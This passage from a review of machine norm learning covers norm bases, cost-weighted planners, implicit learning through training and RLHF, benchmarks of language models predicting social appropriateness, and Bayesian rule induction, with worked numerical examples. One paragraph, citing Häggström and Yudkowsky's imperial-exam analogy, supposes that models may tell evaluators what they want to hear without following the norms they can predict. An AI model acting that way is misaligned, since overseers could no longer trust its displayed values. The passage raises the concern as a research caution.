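Someone still has to supply the norms in the norm base, and Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, tested how readily people can do this. They showed 119 people pictures of everyday scenes, including a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom, and gave them a role in each, such as farm worker. Each person had 60 seconds per scene to type what one is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there.

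People named about 6.4 prescriptions per scene but 5 prohibitions. They also agreed more about prescriptions. On average, 37% of people named each of a scene's ten most common prescriptions, while 27% named each of its ten most common prohibitions. Among these top-ten norms, 87.5% of the prescriptions appeared for only one of the eight scenes, compared with just under half of the prohibitions. People tended to think of the more widely shared norms earlier.

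In a second experiment, people saw a scene and a series of actions, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Half of the actions came from the lists for that scene and half from the lists for other scenes. People accepted 95% of the prescriptions listed for the scene, so they agree with each other far more than the typed lists suggest. But they also accepted 51% of those listed for other scenes, so the typed lists make norms look more specific to a scene than they are.

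The response times are the most useful result for a robot's designer. People took about 1.1 seconds to accept a prescription that belonged to the scene and 1.3 seconds to accept one from another scene. They took longer to accept prohibitions, and were no faster when the prohibition belonged to the scene. Malle and colleagues think that seeing a place brings its prescriptions to mind at once, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action it forbids. For example, people arriving at a beach don't need to think about the prohibition on murder.

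Designers also need numbers for the strength of each norm. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which English speakers recruited online ranked or rated terms such as "suggested" and "forbidden". On the final study's scale of 1 to 11, prescriptions ran from "suggested" at 5.4 through "encouraged", "called for" and "expected" to "required" at 10.3. Prohibitions ran from "frowned upon" at 4.3 through "objectionable", "unacceptable" and "barred" to "forbidden" at 10.6. A designer could ask nurses which word fits a norm and turn their answers into numbers.

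### Building the norm base

In their 2020 methodology, Malle, Rosen and colleagues use experiments like these to build what they call a starting norm base. For a robot that assists nurses, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved. They picture the result as a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, the robot's possible actions, and the strength of the demand. Each slice contains the norms for one context. Most actions have no entry in a given slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant in that context.

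Exceptions make the list of contexts grow. A robot may start with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room and later learn to answer the patient's questions and to announce itself when it brings medication. The later norms seem to contradict the first one. Splitting "patient's room" into narrower contexts, each with its own norms, resolves the conflict.

People then correct the norm base in a game. The robot receives a task, such as taking Ms. Jones her medication, and proposes a plan in text or virtual reality. A human teacher might object that the robot has mistaken the context, is missing a norm, or has given a norm the wrong strength. The game lets the robot make mistakes without hurting anyone. This matters most for prohibitions, because a robot that only watched well-behaved people would seldom see anyone break one. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full design when they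 published it.

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) takes norms directly from English sentences such as "You should not eat in the library" and separates the behavior, the context and the judgement. Olson's system also looks for conflicts among people's stated norms, which may concern the same behavior, a behavior and a special case of it, or behaviors that only partly overlap. In one demonstration, Jan asks a program called SocialBot what Karli likes, and the program refuses to answer because Karli thinks sharing this is impermissible.

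### How a planner uses norms

A planner is the part of a system that works out which actions will achieve a goal. In the design by Malle, Bello and Scheutz, prescriptions give the planner goals, and stronger prescriptions get higher priority. Permissions confirm goals that the robot already has. Prohibitions stop any plan that includes a prohibited action or consequence.

When norms conflict, the robot picks the plan whose violations carry the smallest penalty. A robot should be able to break a moderate prohibition to satisfy a strong prescription, as a person might lie to save a life. Malle and colleagues treat even efficiency as a norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3 on their scale from −1 to +1, so that the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. The robot receives a penalty for breaking norms but no reward for following them, so it can't accumulate endless reward just by not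 breaking prohibitions.

### Kasenberg and Scheutz's method

Kasenberg and Scheutz worked out this kind of planning in detail for a simulated vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleans two rooms while a person moves between them making messes. It has a limited battery, and some messes can damage it.

The method starts with a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Labels record which facts are true in each state, such as that all the rooms are clean.

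Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The researchers also chose a weight for each norm by hand to reflect its importance.

| Norm | Formula, slightly simplified | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are talking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬humanTalks) | 5 |
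| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | G ¬humanInjured | 40,000 |

Software then converts each formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. At every time step, the automaton updates its state based on the current facts, so its state records the robot's compliance with that norm so far. The planner needs this record because some norms depend on past events as well as current conditions in the room.

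Earlier planners of this kind maximised the probability of satisfying all the formulas. When the formulas can't all be satisfied, that probability is zero whatever the robot does, so a plan that leaves some dust scores the same as one that injures somebody.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms for a price. At each time step it chooses a physical action and also chooses, for every norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays where it is, as though the time step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total violation cost is

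cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t),

where the sum runs over all future steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so each step counts slightly less than the one before. Without it, a violation that went on forever would have an infinite cost.

The planner combines the world model and all the automata into one large decision process. It finds the groups of states in which the robot can keep meeting its norms indefinitely, except for suspensions, which carry a penalty. It then calculates the lowest expected violation penalty from each state, and the robot takes the actions that achieve it. After each step, the robot recalculates which norms to count as suspended at earlier steps, because a new event may mean that a different set of past suspensions carries a lower penalty.

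In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for the dirty floor, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. In another test, there is broken glass on the floor, and the person has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage, which has a penalty of 200.

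In the last test, the robot can also warn the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting the call is therefore 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass where it is. Leaving the floor dirty forever adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

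Protecting the person is clearly right, but the choice to leave the glass there forever depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.999, a permanently dirty floor would carry a total penalty of 1,000, and vacuuming would be the better choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. The method also needs exact probabilities for everything that might happen, and has been shown to work only with four norms in a very simple world.

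### A care-home robot at eight o'clock

The norms and probabilities in this example are invented. A care-home robot must bring a resident her medicine at eight. Her door is shut, and nobody answers when the robot knocks. The robot can go in, wait outside or fetch a nurse.

Suppose the staff describe bringing medicine on time as "required", entering a bedroom without an answer as "unacceptable", and calling a nurse away from other work as "frowned upon". If the ends of Malle's scale of words stand for no demand and the strongest possible demand, the three norms get D values of about 0.97, 0.18 and 0.34. The penalty for breaking a norm can then be its distance from "optional" (D = 0.5), doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1, which is |2D − 1|. This gives penalties of 0.94 for late medicine, 0.64 for entering and 0.32 for disturbing a nurse.

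The robot also needs an estimate of how likely the medicine is to be late. Suppose the chance is 30% if the robot fetches a nurse and 80% if it waits.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a nurse | 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Go in | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Wait outside | 0.8 × 0.94 | 0.75 |

The robot fetches a nurse when the value for entering is 0.18. Raising the value to 0.21 slightly weakens the prohibition and lowers the penalty for going in from 0.64 to 0.58, so the robot opens the door.

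Nobody can measure a norm precisely enough to rule out a change that small. In Malle's final study, the 95% confidence interval for the average strength of "unacceptable" runs from 6.84 to 7.78 on the 11-point scale. On the conversion used here, that is roughly 0.16 to 0.21, which includes both values that lead to different decisions. Individual nurses would differ by more. Malle and colleagues suggest using a threshold of normative strength to decide when a robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another. In this case it would make more sense for the robot to ask whenever its two best options are nearly tied.

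Adding up costs creates a further problem. Four acts that people frown upon cost 4 × 0.32 = 1.28, which is more than any single violation can cost on this scale. A robot that used the scale might do something forbidden to avoid four small discourtesies. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by making an injury 8,000 times as costly as an interruption, but they had to make up the number. Malle's ratings can't show how many interruptions would be as bad as an injury. They measure how strong the words sound to people, and Malle leaves open whether the steps between the words are equal.

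Omitting a norm can affect the result more than giving one the wrong value. A nurse whose knock went unanswered would probably wonder first whether the resident had fallen. Suppose the norm base included checking promptly on anyone who doesn't answer, with a D value of 0.9 and so a cost of 0.8, and that both waiting and fetching a nurse would break this norm. Fetching a nurse would then cost 1.40 and waiting 1.55, while going in would still cost 0.64. No small adjustment to the other values would change which action costs least.

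### The cost of checking

The care-home example has three options and a handful of norms, but a working robot would have far more of both. If it can choose among ten actions at each step, it has 100 million possible eight-step plans. Checking each plan against 200 norms would take 20 billion comparisons, and every additional step would multiply that by ten. Malle and colleagues warn of a "computational explosion" if a robot compares every course of action with its whole norm network.

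Kasenberg and Scheutz's method needs exponentially more time and memory as norms are added, even though planning algorithms don't have to go through plans one at a time. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so four norms give 16 combinations for every physical action and 20 norms give more than a million. The number of states also multiplies, because the planner tracks the automata for all the norms together. The researchers say that even moderately sized sets of norms quickly become unmanageable, and they suggest looking for ways to identify in advance which norms are likely to matter.

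The norm cube does this by context, since a robot in the hallway can ignore the norms for patients' rooms. Limiting a robot to one kind of workplace also helps. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its context and ask a person about any goal that isn't among them. They consider these prescriptions, which are usually few, safe to pursue if the robot has activated the right ones. But if the care-home robot followed the right prescription, "bring the medicine at eight", without checking any prohibitions, it would walk straight into the resident's bedroom.

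## Norms absorbed from text and feedback

A nurse who wonders whether a silent resident has fallen probably learned to do so without being given a rule. Malle and colleagues note that signs announcing norms are rare and that people may state norms aloud even more rarely. Machines can also learn norms without explicit rules. In implicit norm learning, developers train a system until its conduct fits a community's norms, without the system storing any norm as a separate item. Language models learned most of what they know about manners this way.

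### How training can produce polite behavior

Suppose a language model is trained on text that includes the sentence "He laughed out loud at the funeral, and everybody stared." After "everybody", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training penalizes it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 3.0 if "stared" got 5% and 1.6 if it got 20%. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A model that learns to predict well will reflect the fact that people stare at those who laugh at funerals but not at those who laugh at parties. Programmers can't correct this rule by editing a line of the program, because no line contains it.

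Because so many people wrote the text, a model's predictions tend towards what is common among them. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* adopts the working assumption that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people work in a similar way, completing a familiar pattern and in effect answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?"

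Developers then adjust the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a user wants help with a condolence card and the model writes two drafts, one of which jokes about the dead man's driving. If the reward model gives each draft a score r, the probability it assigns to raters preferring draft A to draft B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the sober draft scores 1.2 and the joking one scores −0.8, the formula predicts that raters will choose the sober one 88% of the time. After training on such scores, the language model may stop putting jokes in condolence cards, even though no rater stated a rule about them.

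Designers can also give an agent a separate reward for behaving well. The simplest version adds it to the reward for the task, R = R_task + w × R_norm, where R_norm comes from another model trained to judge descriptions of actions. For a robot that stamps forms in a post office, R_task might count the stamped forms and R_norm might go up when the robot helps a customer. The designer has to choose a weight w large enough that the robot stops to help a customer who has dropped her parcels, but small enough that it still stamps the forms.

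### Rules of thumb and a comic strip

Early work on implicit norm learning relied on purpose-built collections of judgements. Social Chemistry 101, which Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, contains about 292,000 short rules for everyday situations. One rule is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. People labelled each rule for traits such as how acceptable the action is and how much social pressure there is to comply. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the situations as those of English-speaking North Americans.

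Each rule in the collection is a separate item, as in a norm base, but a network trained on the collection learns to predict the labels instead of looking up the rules. The network will produce a label for using a leaf blower at six in the morning even if the collection doesn't mention leaf blowers. The collection later became part of the training data for Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on actions people describe to it.

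Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a learned judge of this kind to train agents. They wanted agents to behave acceptably without people having to demonstrate good behavior in every new task. The judge was a classifier that earlier work had trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so each sentence about either boy is already labeled. The classifier was right up to 90% of the time on the comic strip, and 83% and 85% of the time on two other text collections it had not trained on. The researchers call it a normative prior because it biases an agent towards acceptable conduct, whatever the task.

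The agents played three text games, choosing at each step from a list of commands. In the playground game, the player collects sports gear and joins a team meeting, and can also help or interrupt teammates. In the superhero game, the player has to stop a bank robbery. The short route is to beat up an informant and shoot the robber, and the longer one is to do the informant a favor and persuade the robber to surrender. In the post office game, the player is a clerk who earns points for stamping forms and misses the chance to earn some each time it helps somebody. People recruited online wrote three descriptions of each command, so that the researchers' own wording would not decide the result.

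For each description, the classifier produces one number for "acceptable", L₊, and one for "unacceptable", L₋. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using them:

- multiply the task reward by L₊
- multiply the task reward by (L₊ − L₋), which can turn a reward into a penalty
- leave the reward alone, and multiply the score that the agent's own network gives each command by (L₊ − L₋) before the agent chooses

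The last method is a form of policy shaping. Suppose the clerk's network scores stamping at 3 and helping at 2, and L₊ − L₋ is 0.5 for stamping and 1 for helping. Multiplying each score by its difference gives 1.5 for stamping and 2 for helping, so helping becomes more likely to be chosen.

In the superhero game, an agent with only the task reward learned the short, violent route. Both agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the policy-shaping agent did so more than half the time. In the post office, only policy shaping made much difference. The policy-shaping agent took two to six times as many helpful actions as the others, but earned only about 40% of the best task score the researchers observed.

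The formulas may explain why the other two agents rarely helped anyone in the post office. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by a high mark for good conduct is still zero. But this can't be the full explanation, because one of these agents spent about 40% of its playground actions on things the task didn't require.

Some of those playground actions may have been unkind. The researchers counted every action the task didn't need as normative, except those that lost the game, so teasing a teammate would seem to count as much as helping one. The classifier wasn't a reliable judge of teasing either. On average, it gave descriptions of making fun of others 0.32 for acceptable and 0.20 for unacceptable, while walking south got 0.28 and 0.37. Wording also affected the agents' behavior. With one of the three sets of descriptions, a superhero agent went back to mixing violent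 and peaceful actions.

The superhero result still shows that a separate reward for conduct can change which route an agent takes. The weak part was the classifier that judged conduct, because it was small and had learned norms only from a comic strip about well-behaved Western children.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Language models trained on far more text predict social norms much more accurately. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviors with one of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked language models to estimate the average rating that people in the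 United States would give each scenario, repeating the question five times and averaging the answers.

They then compared each model's typical distance from the human average with each participant's. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, was off by 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 people. People could give only whole numbers, so the researchers repeated the comparison after rounding the models' answers.

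| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat, with rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 tracked the differences between scenarios best, accounting for 91% of the variation in the human averages against 89% for GPT-4.5, even though its average error was larger. A model can track these differences well and still have a large average error if its ratings are consistently too high or too low.

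Some individual errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. It rated reading in church 2.7 (people said 6.4) and running at a football game 7.8 (people said 4.6). The three later models were all within about 1.1 points of people's rating for waving, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated reading in class about five points lower than people did.

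The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. All four rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling at the movies too low. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some correlation is inevitable, because a chance error in the human average shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. But the averages had a typical standard error of 0.32 points, which is too small to explain most of the correlation.

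Strimling and colleagues offer explanations they admit are speculative. People asked about reading in church may think of hymns and prayers, while the models may have treated it as reading a novel during the service. The word "mumble" sounds negative, but mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. Films and books may show kissing in cinemas far more often than it happens, and rarely mention the people in the row behind. The survey's very short descriptions may partly explain the first two cases, since a model and a person can apply the same norms to different scenes.

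### People and models had different tasks

The comparison with people is uneven because the models predicted an average, while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rates kissing on a bus at 2 and the other half rates it at 8. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while every person is off by 3, even if they all know exactly how opinion divides.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still fair, because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a personal taste. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for scenarios on which people disagree, where predicting the average gives the biggest advantage.

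A follow-up tested this by asking 320 people to estimate the averages themselves. Six language models still clearly beat the average person (*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026). Many people gave extreme answers even though they were estimating an average. The main finding holds in this fairer test, though beating the average person is a weaker result than beating everyone.

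The follow-up also shows that averaging several models' estimates helped little, because the models made the same mistakes. People's mistakes differ from one person to the next, so averaging many people's estimates largely cancels them out. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked better than using either alone. A company that used one language model to check another's judgments about manners would therefore miss many errors that a few people might catch.

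Newer models have not consistently extended the American result to other societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that, averaged over 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was closer to a society's average than 46% of its respondents, Gemini 3.1 Pro than 58%, and Claude Opus 4.6 than 82%.

None of these studies tested whether a model follows the norms it can predict. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, Häggström (2025) praises the 2025 study but warns against confusing knowledge of norms with an inclination to follow them. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to the civil service exams of imperial China, in which candidates had to write convincing essays about Confucian ethics. The exams selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they lived by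 those ethics.

Researchers can get slightly closer to how models behave by asking for their own judgements. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, 21 models read about someone who either helped or did not help another person, and then judged whether the potential helper deserved a good or bad reputation. When the other person was in good standing, every model except Llama 2 7B approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. Theorists had already found that the norms best at sustaining cooperation share this pattern. These models therefore apply a norm consistently when judging others, but people can do the same without always following the norm themselves.

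### Dilemmas from Danish radio

A phrase such as "read in church" leaves out nearly all the details that would matter in a real case. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) argue that survey-style questions tend to oversimplify everyday moral dilemmas. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore measured norm alignment with 3,023 dilemmas that listeners submitted to *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio program in which a panel, usually of three guests, gives advice. In one, a woman's partner, Finn, goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. The woman doesn't want to forbid the walks, but the secrecy bothers her.

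Each model received a dilemma and a request for advice, with no sign that this was a test. Other language models then broke the model's answer and the panel's discussion into separate pieces of advice, marked each as recommended or discouraged, and looked for matches between the two. Two pieces matched if they involved the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people.

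The researchers calculated two scores from the matches. Stated agreement is the number of matches on which both sides take the same stance, divided by the total pieces of advice from both sides. Explicit agreement is that same number divided by the number of matches. Suppose a model gives six pieces of advice and the panel gives eight, with four matches and the same stance on three of them. Stated agreement is 3/14 (0.21) and explicit agreement is 3/4 (0.75). The overall score is the average of the two, 0.48.

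Mistral Small 3.2, one of the smaller models, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed at 0.522, 0.521 and 0.516, which are not statistically distinguishable. Odin Large, from a Danish provider, scored lowest of these at 0.484. All the models agreed with the panel more on some topics than on others, and the topics with more agreement included nuisance neighbors and shared living.

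These numbers understate how closely the models agree with the panel. If a model and the panel gave identical lists of advice, with each piece matching exactly one other, stated agreement would be only 0.5 and the overall score 0.75. The formula also penalizes length, because each suggestion that the panel didn't make increases the denominator. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer advice, while the larger Mistral model produced long lists of instructions. So the ranking may partly reflect how closely each model's style resembles a radio guest's.

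The design has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. Producers may pick entertaining dilemmas over typical ones, and guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. Gemma 3 was one of the models tested and also did the matching. Nobody has checked the final scores against people's judgements of how well the advice fits Danish norms. Good advice also differs from a norm. Most people would tell the woman to talk to Finn, but few would reproach her if she didn't.

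The study still tests whether a model brings up the right considerations without a list of options, which the survey could not test. On this harder task, the evidence supports comparisons between models much better than claims that models match or exceed people.

### What a learned reward leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids surveys and panels by inferring a reward from how people behave. But people can have different reasons for the same behavior. Write the reward for an action as

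R(a) = u(a) + s(a),

where u(a) is how much people want to do it for its own sake and s(a) is what they gain by meeting others' demands. If people choose according to the total, their choices reveal at most the total. A value of 5 could come entirely from desire, entirely from social demand, or from any mixture.

If equally many customers in a coffee shop take milk and wait in line, a learned reward could give both behaviors the same score. A robot using that reward could mistake waiting in line for a preference and serve a man who pushes to the front because he dislikes queues, or mistake taking milk for a norm and object when someone orders black coffee. Customers' reactions to exceptions would show the robot which behavior is the norm, but if everyone takes milk and waits in line, it won't see any such reactions.

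Watching people when they are alone helps a little in telling norms from preferences. Someone who stops doing something when nobody can see was probably doing it because others demanded it. But many people follow a norm in private because they accept it, and their behavior then looks just like a preference.

Ratings also fail to separate norm violations from other faults. One rater might give an answer a 2 because it is rude, and another might give it a 2 because it is dull. Developers can ask about rudeness separately, but then they have decided in advance which distinction matters. Text is better evidence of what people treat as a norm, because they write angry messages about queue-jumpers but hardly ever about people who drink black coffee. A language model can learn from these messages the difference between breaking a norm and having a different taste, but a single reward score does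 not preserve that difference.

A learned reward can also fail to distinguish people's roles. Suppose a robot watches a class of 24 pupils and a teacher. The teacher always speaks without raising her hand, and each pupil does so 5% of the time. If the robot pools everyone's behavior, it finds that people speak this way on about 9% of occasions. It then learns to treat speaking without a raised hand as something to avoid, and wrongly rates the teacher's behavior as the worst in the class.

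The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on the role as well as the action, but someone has to tell the robot that roles matter, or it has to learn that the relevant difference is being the teacher, not being tall or standing up. Even a correct reward for the teacher would describe only what she does. She requires pupils to raise their hands but never does so herself, so a robot that learned to act as she does could miss the rule completely. The robot also has to know its own role. A classroom robot is neither a teacher nor a pupil, and neither group's behavior shows whether it may interrupt.

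## Inferring the rules of an unfamiliar community

Like a new pupil, a robot entering a classroom may not know whether it is allowed to interrupt. General knowledge of classrooms helps only so far, because this class may have its own rules, which the robot has to learn there. Normative competence is the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and to act on them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ability from the knowledge a model gains in training. A language model may predict very accurately how Americans feel about crying on a bus and still be unable to learn the rules of a group that nobody has written about.

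### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues sort a newcomer's evidence into instruction, behavior, the consequences of behavior, and approval or disapproval.

Instruction is the most direct way to learn a community's rules. A newcomer who hears "Everybody here makes a donation" learns that donating is common, and the choice between "suggested" and "required" shows whether the community demands it. But instructions always leave something out, such as how quiet is quiet enough around a sleeping patient.

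Evidence from behavior is easier to find. A visitor to a cafeteria checks whether other people carry their own dishes away, and children infer norms from what people do at the age of two or three. But people may do something only because they like it, such as putting milk in their coffee. Uniformity is a weak clue that a behavior follows a norm. At a beach stand, people wait in line for ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways. However, people also walk upright in much the same way, which Malle and colleagues attribute to anatomy.

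The consequences of an act help more in identifying norms. Everyone at the stand would rather have their ice cream at once, and people seldom give up what they want for no reason, so their waiting suggests a norm. An act that benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door, also suggests one. A rare act that plainly hurts somebody, such as taking another person's ice cream, is probably prohibited. To use this evidence, a machine has to work out what people want and what they gave up by their actions. In 2019, Malle and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could do this.

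Disapproval, such as scolding a queue-jumper, is the clearest sign of a norm. Approval is less informative because people mostly give it to those who do more than a norm requires, rather than those who merely follow it, such as customers who stand in line.

### Prohibitions that everyone obeys

Suppose visitors to a museum must not touch the statues, and none of them ever does. A robot could watch them walk, look and talk for a week without seeing any action that revealed the rule. It would see no disapproval either, because nobody would have broken the rule. Malle and colleagues point out that people express disapproval less often in communities with high compliance, which is where one would want to train a robot.

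Malle and colleagues don't want machines to learn norms by trial and error around people, for example by touching a statue to see what happens. They also suspect that building a realistic virtual world for this kind of learning could be as hard as building the norms in from the start.

The absence of an act is also evidence if the observer had reason to expect the act. If hundreds of hungry visitors walk past a bowl of sweets and nobody takes one, something is probably stopping them.

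### Treating norms as hypotheses

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learning agent that assumes the agents around it pursue their own interests while complying with a shared set of norms. To infer these norms, it keeps a list of candidates and updates the probability of each one as it watches the other agents.

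A candidate norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it hasn't. Norms come in two forms:

- A prohibition specifies some actions and an effect. An agent violates it by taking one of those actions and bringing about the effect, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and lies on somebody else's land.
- An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Without the time limit, a lazy cleaner could always be about to start.

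The learner starts by giving each candidate rule a low probability (5% in the experiments) of being a norm that everyone follows, apart from occasional lapses. Assuming that norms are shared saves a lot of work, because the learner can pool its observations of all the other agents and doesn't have to guess what each one believes about the rules.

After each observed action, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

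new P(norm) ∝ P(action, if the norm holds) × old P(norm).

To find the probability of the action, the learner plans from the other agent's position. For each available action a, it estimates a value Q(a), which is the reward the other agent can expect from then on, minus any penalty for violating the norm. It assumes the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to e^Q(a). Under this assumption, agents that know a norm are less likely to break it but sometimes still do.

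The learner also has to decide how to act on beliefs that are still uncertain. It subtracts the expected cost of violations from its ordinary reward R:

R′ = R − Σ P(v) × C(v) × v,

where the sum runs over the candidate norms. P(v) is the learner's current belief in a norm, C(v) is the cost it attaches to breaking it, and v is 1 if the action would break it and 0 otherwise. If an apple is worth 1, breaking the norm costs 1, and the learner is 60% sure that the norm exists, taking the apple is worth 0.4. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner also paid for violations, but its designers had told it what the norms were.

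Exact inference would have to consider every possible combination of norms, and 68 candidate norms have about 300 billion billion combinations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore have the learner update its belief in each norm separately. When it acts, the learner either obeys every norm it considers at least 95% likely, or draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs and obeys those for a few steps. It collects rewards without breaking the prohibitions until something triggers an obligation, then works on the obligation until it is fulfilled.

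### An update with numbers

This example is hypothetical, but the prior, the violation penalty and the 95% threshold match the experiments. A learner watches an agent standing next to an apple on somebody else's land. The agent can take the apple, which is worth 1, or walk past, which is worth 0. If a norm forbids taking the apple, the violation carries a penalty of 1, so taking it is also worth 0.

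| | Agent walks past | Agent takes the apple |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Norm | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent walks past. The learner's belief in the norm becomes

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.089,

so it rises from 5% to about 9%. One apple proves little, but each further refusal multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. After ten refusals the belief stands at 96%, and the learner starts to leave such apples alone. It doesn't matter whether it has watched one agent ten times or ten agents once. If an eleventh agent then takes an apple, the belief drops to 94.7%, just under the threshold, and the learner no longer treats the norm as binding.

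The method works because the agents want apples. Suppose instead that the forbidden act is so unpleasant that it is worth −5 even without a norm. Agents would then avoid it 99.3% of the time without a norm and 99.8% of the time with one, so the learner would need nearly 1,400 observations to reach 95%. This hardly matters among people, since nobody is tempted, but a robot doesn't share people's dislikes and might need rules that few people do, such as not washing cups with a toilet brush.

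### The orchard and the river

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world they adapted from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent environments. The agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby but more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

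In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed up to five norms. These included rules against taking apples from other agents' land and stripping an orchard bare, and duties to clean the river and give the cleaner apples in return. The learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps. Earlier methods, which learn habits instead of rules, needed millions of steps.

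The learner never became confident that the farmer had a duty to pay, and its belief in that duty averaged only 40% at the end. A farmer had to chase its cleaner across the map to hand over the apples, and when it failed, the learner often took this as a sign that no such duty existed. People can usually see a colleague miss a deadline without doubting that the deadline exists.

The learner also came to believe in many norms that didn't exist. With five norms in force, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. These averages suggest that it believed in about 13 norms, about nine of them false. With a single norm in force, only 6% of the norms it believed in were real.

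Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with pollution limits of 30% and 40%. Because the learner judges each norm separately, evidence that one norm already explains also raises its belief in the others. Other false norms came from coincidence. The learner detects prohibitions that everyone obeys by noticing what nobody does, so it also infers some prohibitions that don't exist. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone moving beside a river that dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden then. An agent that obeyed this rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

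With all five norms in force, the agents collected more reward in total, and few of the apple fields dried out, whereas the fields dried out quickly without them. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. Rules against picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the apples they saved went uneaten.

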